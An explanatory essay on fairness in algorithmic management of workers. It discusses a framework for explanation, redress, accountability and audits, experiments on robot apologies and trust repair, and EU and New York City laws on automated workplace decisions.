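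For *Do algorithms play fair?* (2025), Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues surveyed 435 Uber drivers about the fairness of the algorithms that allocate their work and evaluate their performance. Université Laval's *Les algorithmes gestionnaires d'Uber sont-ils perçus comme équitables?* (2025) reports that voice, the ability to express a view and contest unfair treatment, counted toward the perceived fairness of matching drivers with passengers, but not of evaluations. Drivers judged the fairness of evaluations mainly by their consistency, lack of bias and respect for ethical standards.

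This is surprising, since a bad evaluation seems like the decision a worker would most want to contest. Nura Jabagi, who led the study, thinks the difference arises because drivers know more about how Uber evaluates them than about how it matches them with passengers. If so, drivers who want a say in decisions may partly want to know how those decisions are made. But the survey asked drivers about the system they already had, so it doesn't show how they would react if Uber added a better way to contest a rating.

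The survey also found that drivers who thought the algorithms were fair tended to be more satisfied with their work and to feel more supported by the company (Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues, *Fair Dealings with Algorithms?*, 2024). The fairness of outcomes was particularly important for feeling supported (Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues, *Fairness in Algorithmic Management*, 2024).

### When an unfair system feels fair

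The main objection to these affordances is that a persuasive explanation can make workers content with a bad decision. According to Université Laval, Jabagi argues that workers who understand an algorithm accept unfavorable results more readily and behave like good losers. She recommends reassuring Uber drivers that the matching system uses accurate information and that the company evaluates them ethically. This is good advice if both claims are true, but otherwise it could discourage drivers from making justified complaints. Understanding dynamic pricing would not have made the drivers in the British audit whose hourly pay fell after its introduction any better off.

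Giving a system human-like traits can have a similar effect. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* reports two experiments, with 258 and 248 employees, in which an algorithmic manager broke a promise. In the first, employees judged the outcome less fair when the promise was transactional (roughly, about pay or other material terms) than when it concerned the working relationship. The difference was especially large when the manager lacked human-like traits. The researchers present this as a benefit of adding such traits, but the benefit is less clear for a worker who still hasn't received what the company promised her.

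Robert and colleagues see part of this danger and warn that a system should not lead Adam to assume that "more transparent data means his performance review was evaluated fairly". Their framework also requires companies to check outcomes, which should reveal an unfair result even if nobody complains. In the shop, a count of busy shifts would reveal the unfair effect of the past-sales rule, even if the chatbot explained the rule convincingly.

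The checks are well suited to pay and shifts, where the company can count what people get, but less so to reviews, because there may be no independent record of the score Adam deserved. The framework measures interactional fairness by whether workers understand the information, are satisfied with it and feel respected. A false but pleasant explanation could do well on all three. The framework also largely lets employers define fairness, so an employer could choose a definition its system already meets.

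The company could test whether its explanations are true. Suppose the system's explanation is that Adam scored 62 out of 100 mainly because he filed six reports late. The company can rerun the same model with all six reports on time. If the score stays at 62, the explanation is wrong, even if Adam found it clear and polite. The "if/then" simulation that Robert and colleagues propose could let Adam run this test himself, if it uses the model that scored him and not a simplified copy.

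## Correcting unfair decisions and holding someone responsible

If Adam reruns the model and finds that its explanation was false, he still has a score of 62. Someone has to correct the score, along with any bonus or promotion that depended on it. This is redress, the fourth step of the framework. Robert and colleagues found it in none of the 25 design papers they reviewed, and they want designers to plan for it before a system goes into use. The system should be able to detect that it has treated someone unfairly and give that person a way to remedy it.

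A system can't easily detect unfair decisions on its own. Software that scores Sue on annual sales would need a second measure, such as monthly sales, to detect the mistake, and a company that had thought of that measure could have used it from the start.

### What each worker is owed

Robert and colleagues suggest that the system estimate Sue's back pay and recommend it to human resources. The company can't work out what it owes her until it settles on a definition of fair pay. Suppose it discovers its mistake after eight months. If raises follow monthly sales, Sue's raise should have been $6,600 a year, so the company owes her $4,400. If they follow annual sales, it owes her $2,200, and if both managers face the same $1 million sales threshold, it owes her nothing.

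The company also has to raise Sue's salary, or she will lose another $550 every month. Later percentage raises would be smaller too, because they would start from a lower salary. Robert and colleagues add that Sue may have suffered distress, and they doubt that software should put a price on it. Their caution seems right, but she will get no compensation for the distress unless a person considers it.

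They also suggest giving Sue priority for a raise when she returns, or a promotion that reflects her past performance. Neither compensates her for the eight months unless the company adds back pay. If the budget for raises is fixed, one of her colleagues may have to wait for a raise.

The company probably owes money to other women as well as Sue. In this invented company, eight women took leave, and four of them sold at a rate that deserved a raise. If only Sue complains and the company corrects only her pay, the other three remain underpaid.

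Employees treated unfairly by AI may never complain. Chao and Choi (2026) report that people are more likely to accept bad news when AI made the decision than when a person did. Tian and colleagues found the reverse for unexplained job rejections, so the effect may depend on the situation. The HKUST Business Review warns that people may also be less aware of bias in AI than in humans. It recommends regular audits, formal appeals and human review.

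Brandon's remedy depends on what went wrong. If the system failed to follow a fair procedure and gave him no busy shifts, it could give him priority the following week. A week of quiet shifts earns him $150 in commission, which is $125 less than the $275 he would average if he and Dennis shared the busy ones. A week with all five busy shifts earns him $400, which makes up the loss. But it leaves Dennis with $150 that week, although he did nothing wrong. The shop could avoid this by paying Brandon the $125 instead.

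Giving an employee priority for a week won't fix an unfair procedure. If Brandon got that priority, he would outsell Dennis that week, and the past-sales rule would give Brandon the busy shifts every week after.

Robert and colleagues recognize that the shop may need a new procedure, and suggest considering performance or seniority as well as availability. But using performance could bring back the past-sales rule, and using seniority would favor the same people every week. The researchers also accept that the shop may have to stop using AI for scheduling if it keeps producing unfair results. Charles would then need some other check on his favoritism.

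If the performance review system hid some of the criteria from Adam and Beth, it should show them those criteria immediately. If it has to withhold something, such as anonymous comments from colleagues, it should explain why. This information would help Beth prepare for her next review but would not change her current score, so she may also need a new review.

When an employee feels disrespected, Robert and colleagues suggest that the system apologize, perhaps in a more sensitive tone. If Adam feels disrespected because a machine reviewed him, another message from the software seems unlikely to help, so Cathy should apologize herself.

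### Whether machine apologies work

Robert has studied machine apologies with Connor Esterwood, then his doctoral student at Michigan. The robots in their experiments were coworkers, not managers. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports an experiment in which 400 people worked online in a virtual warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes while the participant checked the serial numbers. In one group, the robot made no mistakes. In the others, it got the third, sixth and ninth boxes wrong, and after each mistake it apologized, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group.

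Participants had already rated how much the robot could feel emotions and act on intentions. Esterwood and Robert concluded that these perceptions influence how well apologies and denials work. The same apology might therefore work on one person but not another. The stakes were also low, since a mistake could make a participant lose a point and a chance at a $5 bonus.

In another of their experiments, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), none of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored its trustworthiness after three mistakes. Robert also pointed out that people who stop trusting a robot may work around it, perform worse and lose their jobs.

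Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect of trust repair "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence in an online experiment. Compensation was the most effective, increasing people's trust in the robot and their willingness to work with it. This suggests that back pay may work better than an apology or explanation after an unfair decision, though trusting a robot teammate is not the same as judging that an employer has made amends.

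In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining a harm as an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, but explaining it as a choice repaired only people's belief in their partner's ability, not in its benevolence or integrity. The results were similar for human and robot partners. The shop chose its past-sales rule, so explaining this honestly to Brandon might restore little trust, and falsely blaming a technical error could restore more.

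*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* reports experiments on human-like design in robot managers, rather than on apologies. Participants imagined working for two years under either "Robo3000", which they could reach only by chat, or a manager named "Lily" or "Noah Adams", which had a human-like picture and an office on their floor. In the first experiment, after the manager broke promises about raises and bonuses, participants rated the fairness of their outcomes very low, at 1.88 out of 7 under Robo3000 and 2.42 under the human-like manager.

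In the second experiment, the scores for broken promises about pay were 3.20 and 3.35, and the researchers found no direct effect like the earlier one. They found an indirect effect through how rigid the manager seemed. But with promises about pay, the human-like design reduced perceived rigidity only from 6.13 to 5.88 out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With promises about support and personal growth, it raised perceived rigidity from 5.36 to 6.00.

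This is weak support for their suggestion that companies consider human-like features, which they warn could undermine accountability. Human-like design may even make an apology less effective. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which people saw less integrity in a human-like robot than in a machine-like one when it apologized, denied fault or made a promise.

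A company might reasonably let software apologize for a minor scheduling error. The HKUST Business Review (2025) describes studies that compared identical messages from AI and human managers. The AI's perceived lack of benevolence mattered less in routine work, such as processing time-off requests, than where employees needed empathy. An apology for an unfair performance review seems better coming from a person who can change the score.

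### Punishing someone when software made the decision

Robert and colleagues don't explain how retributive justice would apply to software. Their closest example is removing an AI system that keeps producing unfair results. Removal protects workers from further harm, but it is more like withdrawing a faulty tool than punishing an offender.

Robert and his coauthors cite research that workers are less likely to do something if they expect to be punished for it. A scheduling program doesn't expect punishment. Its developers could retrain it with a penalty for unequal schedules, but that would be repairing the program rather than punishing it, and they could do the same before anyone had been harmed.

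Punishment therefore has to fall on people or organizations. If Charles overrides a fair schedule to help Dennis, the company can discipline Charles. If a vendor ignored warnings about its model, the company could end the contract or a regulator could fine the vendor. In Sue's case, nobody may have noticed the effect of leave on annual sales. If so, no one may deserve punishment, but she should still get her back pay.

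Restorative justice has a similar problem. Software can't meaningfully take part in agreeing on a remedy, so someone with the authority to change the software would have to take its place.

### Autonomy, accountability and audits

Robert and colleagues leave seven questions open: how to protect workers' privacy, how much autonomy to give the AI, how to reflect an organization's context in the AI's design, whom the AI should be fair to, whether to aim for equity or equality, who is accountable for the AI's actions, and how to make the AI auditable.

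Robert and his coauthors describe several levels of autonomy for a system that addresses unfairness. It could only identify the unfairness, recommend a remedy, act after a manager approves, or act immediately. The right level may depend on the situation, and they ask whether AI should be involved in questions of fairness at all. One reasonable test is how much harm a mistaken remedy would do. The scheduler could offer Brandon first choice of next week's busy shifts without asking anyone, but it should not discipline Charles for favoritism by itself.

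Human approval can also bring bias back. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations. Because they wanted to protect workplace relationships, they reintroduced the bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove. If Cathy can change Adam's rating, someone else should check her changes.

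Robert and colleagues define accountability as identifying who is legally and financially answerable for what the AI does. They assume this is mainly the employer, but acknowledge that it isn't always. In their example, a company outsources hiring to a firm with a biased system. The firm's AI chose the variables and the company supplied the data, so either or both could have caused the bias.

The same could happen to Sue. Suppose a vendor's model uses annual sales, and her employer's files don't include months worked. The vendor can blame the incomplete data and the employer can blame the model. If Sue has to prove how much each contributed to the error, she may never get her $4,400. It would be fairer for the employer to pay her first and then recover a share from the vendor. The employer chose the vendor and can write this arrangement into their contract, while Sue had no say in either.

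Subcontracting can divide responsibility further, since a courier may follow one company's app while another company employs her. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber representing the state governments, has suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support banning subcontracted labor in the sector.

An audit can help to establish the cause of an unfair decision. Robert and colleagues define it as an inspection of a system's logic, decision criteria and data sources, which people can do by walking through the logic, checking the code or running simulations. They see two places for it:

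- Before deployment, after the checks on data and model, a simulation can show what decisions the system would make.
- After redress, an audit can trace what caused the unfairness.

Sue's company could have run the previous year's records of all 80 managers through the model. It would have seen that none of the eight women who took leave got a raise, if someone had thought to count them separately. After paying Sue, the company could trace the error to annual sales and correct the other women's pay too.

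These audits are mainly for the organization's leaders, who may not want to publish an embarrassing result. The British Uber audit was different because drivers obtained their own data and worked with outside researchers.

### Who decides what is fair

The main objection to the framework is that the employer defines fairness. Sue's company could decide that fair pay means holding everyone to the same $1 million bar. Its system could apply that rule consistently to accurate data and pass its own evaluation. The company would then have found no unfairness and would owe Sue nothing.

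Under the framework, workers can comment or complain, but the employer still decides what to do about it. Robert and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their framework largely assumes "organizations have the primary say on what is or is not fair" and would need supplementing where laws or regulators set the standard. But they treat this mostly as a question of compliance and give less attention to what happens when workers and employers disagree.

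For *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2022) held workshops on AI for performance evaluation with employees, employers and human resources teams, and experts in AI and business. The groups had different views of fairness. Tensions also arose over accuracy, transparency, how well people could interpret the decisions, and the trade-off between productivity and inhumanity.

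If the parties disagree about what fairness is, an employer that picks a definition alone is taking a side. Workshops like these could reveal the disagreement before the company builds anything, but the company can ignore what it hears. Collective bargaining gives workers more power, since a union could refuse a pay system that doesn't adjust for leave. Legislation can set a minimum standard even where there is no union.

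There is still a good case for design inside firms. An employer can correct its sales data this month, while a law may take years. Laws also tend to set general duties, so someone still has to decide how a scheduler should share out busy shifts or what an explanation should contain. Employers have some reason to do this well if unfair treatment makes people work less or leave. That incentive is weakest when workers can't easily find another job or can't tell that they are underpaid, and those workers most need bargaining or law.

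### What the law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital labor platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest decisions. The directive requires several things that Robert and colleagues only recommend or leave open.

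| | The 2020 framework | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A feature that helps workers understand a decision | A right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports, with written reasons for serious ones, such as suspending an account or refusing pay |
| Human review | Useful where a procedure needs human knowledge; the AI's autonomy remains an open question | A right to request a review and get a reply within two weeks; a person must take any decision to suspend or terminate an account |
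| Correction | Back pay, priority, a new procedure, disclosure or an apology | If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks, or offer compensation if it can't |

The directive also requires platforms to take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the system or ending its use. This resembles the audit after redress. But the duty to rectify applies only when a decision infringes somebody's rights. A courier who keeps getting the worst delivery slots may have been treated unfairly without being able to show that any right was infringed. Robert and colleagues' idea of redress is broader because it covers any unfairness the organization recognizes, though the organization decides what counts.

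Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having the required laws. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, points to Lithuania as the fourth.

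About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines. A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce these rights against a private platform. Stawiska reports that unions also warn of plans by some governments to weaken existing labor laws.

The directive would not help Sue, Brandon, Adam or Beth, who work for ordinary firms. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, does cover ordinary employers. It bars them from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify the people the tools will assess.

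The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In Sue's company, 40% of women and 50% of men got raises, which gives a ratio of 0.8. American federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the company would narrowly avoid that finding, even though none of the women who took leave got a raise. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to compensate anyone after a bad result. It also wouldn't apply to Sue's raise unless the raise came with a promotion.
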